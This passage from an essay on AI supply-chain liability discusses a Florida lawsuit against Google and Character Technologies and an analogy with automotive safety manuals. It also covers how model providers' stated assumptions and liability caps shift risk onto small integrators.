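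A Florida lawsuit involved a supplier whose position was closer to that of a model provider. After her son's suicide, a mother sued Google and Character Technologies, which runs a service for chatting with artificial characters. In May 2025, a federal judge allowed claims against Google to proceed, partly on the theory that the company had supplied a component and taken a substantial part in integrating it. The judge ruled only that the allegations were sufficient for the case to continue. But under that theory, a supplier that helps a customer with integration may increase its own legal exposure, which could discourage conversations like those Renesas had with carmakers about its assumptions.

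### Do assumptions pass the risk to weaker companies?

Safety manuals could make the integrator's position worse. The provider would choose the conditions, and a small shop could not negotiate them. If the manual listed as many assumptions as the SPC570S manual, the provider could probably find one the shop had not met and use it to reject a complaint. The shop might accept such terms because every other provider offered similar ones.

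A licence that supplies a model "as is" already leaves the shop with the whole loss, without even telling it the model's failure rate. A safety manual would at least hold the provider to a stated rate. Suppose the agent issues forbidden refunds in 1% of the relevant conversations instead of the guaranteed 0.1%. If the shop can show that it used the tested model version, included its whole policy in the instructions and supplied correct order records, the likely cause is the model or the provider's tests. Without written conditions, the provider could blame the shop's instructions and the shop could blame the model. *Safety Element out of Context* reports the same difficulty in car supply chains.

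The reply is convincing only for conditions the integrator can control and check, such as a refund limit. A fair contract would also let the integrator claim for a loss that its breach did not contribute to. If the shop skipped its monthly review in March, the provider should not be able to use this against a claim for a wrong refund on 1 March, which the review could not have prevented. The contract could require the provider to show that the breach contributed to the loss, since the provider knows much more about the model.

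Even then, the shop could win the argument about fault and still recover at most €4,800. To move any real risk back to the provider, the contract would need a higher liability limit for losses that occur even though the integrator has met the assumptions. A provider would probably charge more for that higher limit, or offer it only for uses it had tested thoroughly.

The law could put more of this risk on providers, but they might then withdraw. Schnurr warns that suppliers may withhold their products from high-risk uses if duties to share information seem uncertain or excessive, and that this would be especially harmful in fields such as medical treatment.
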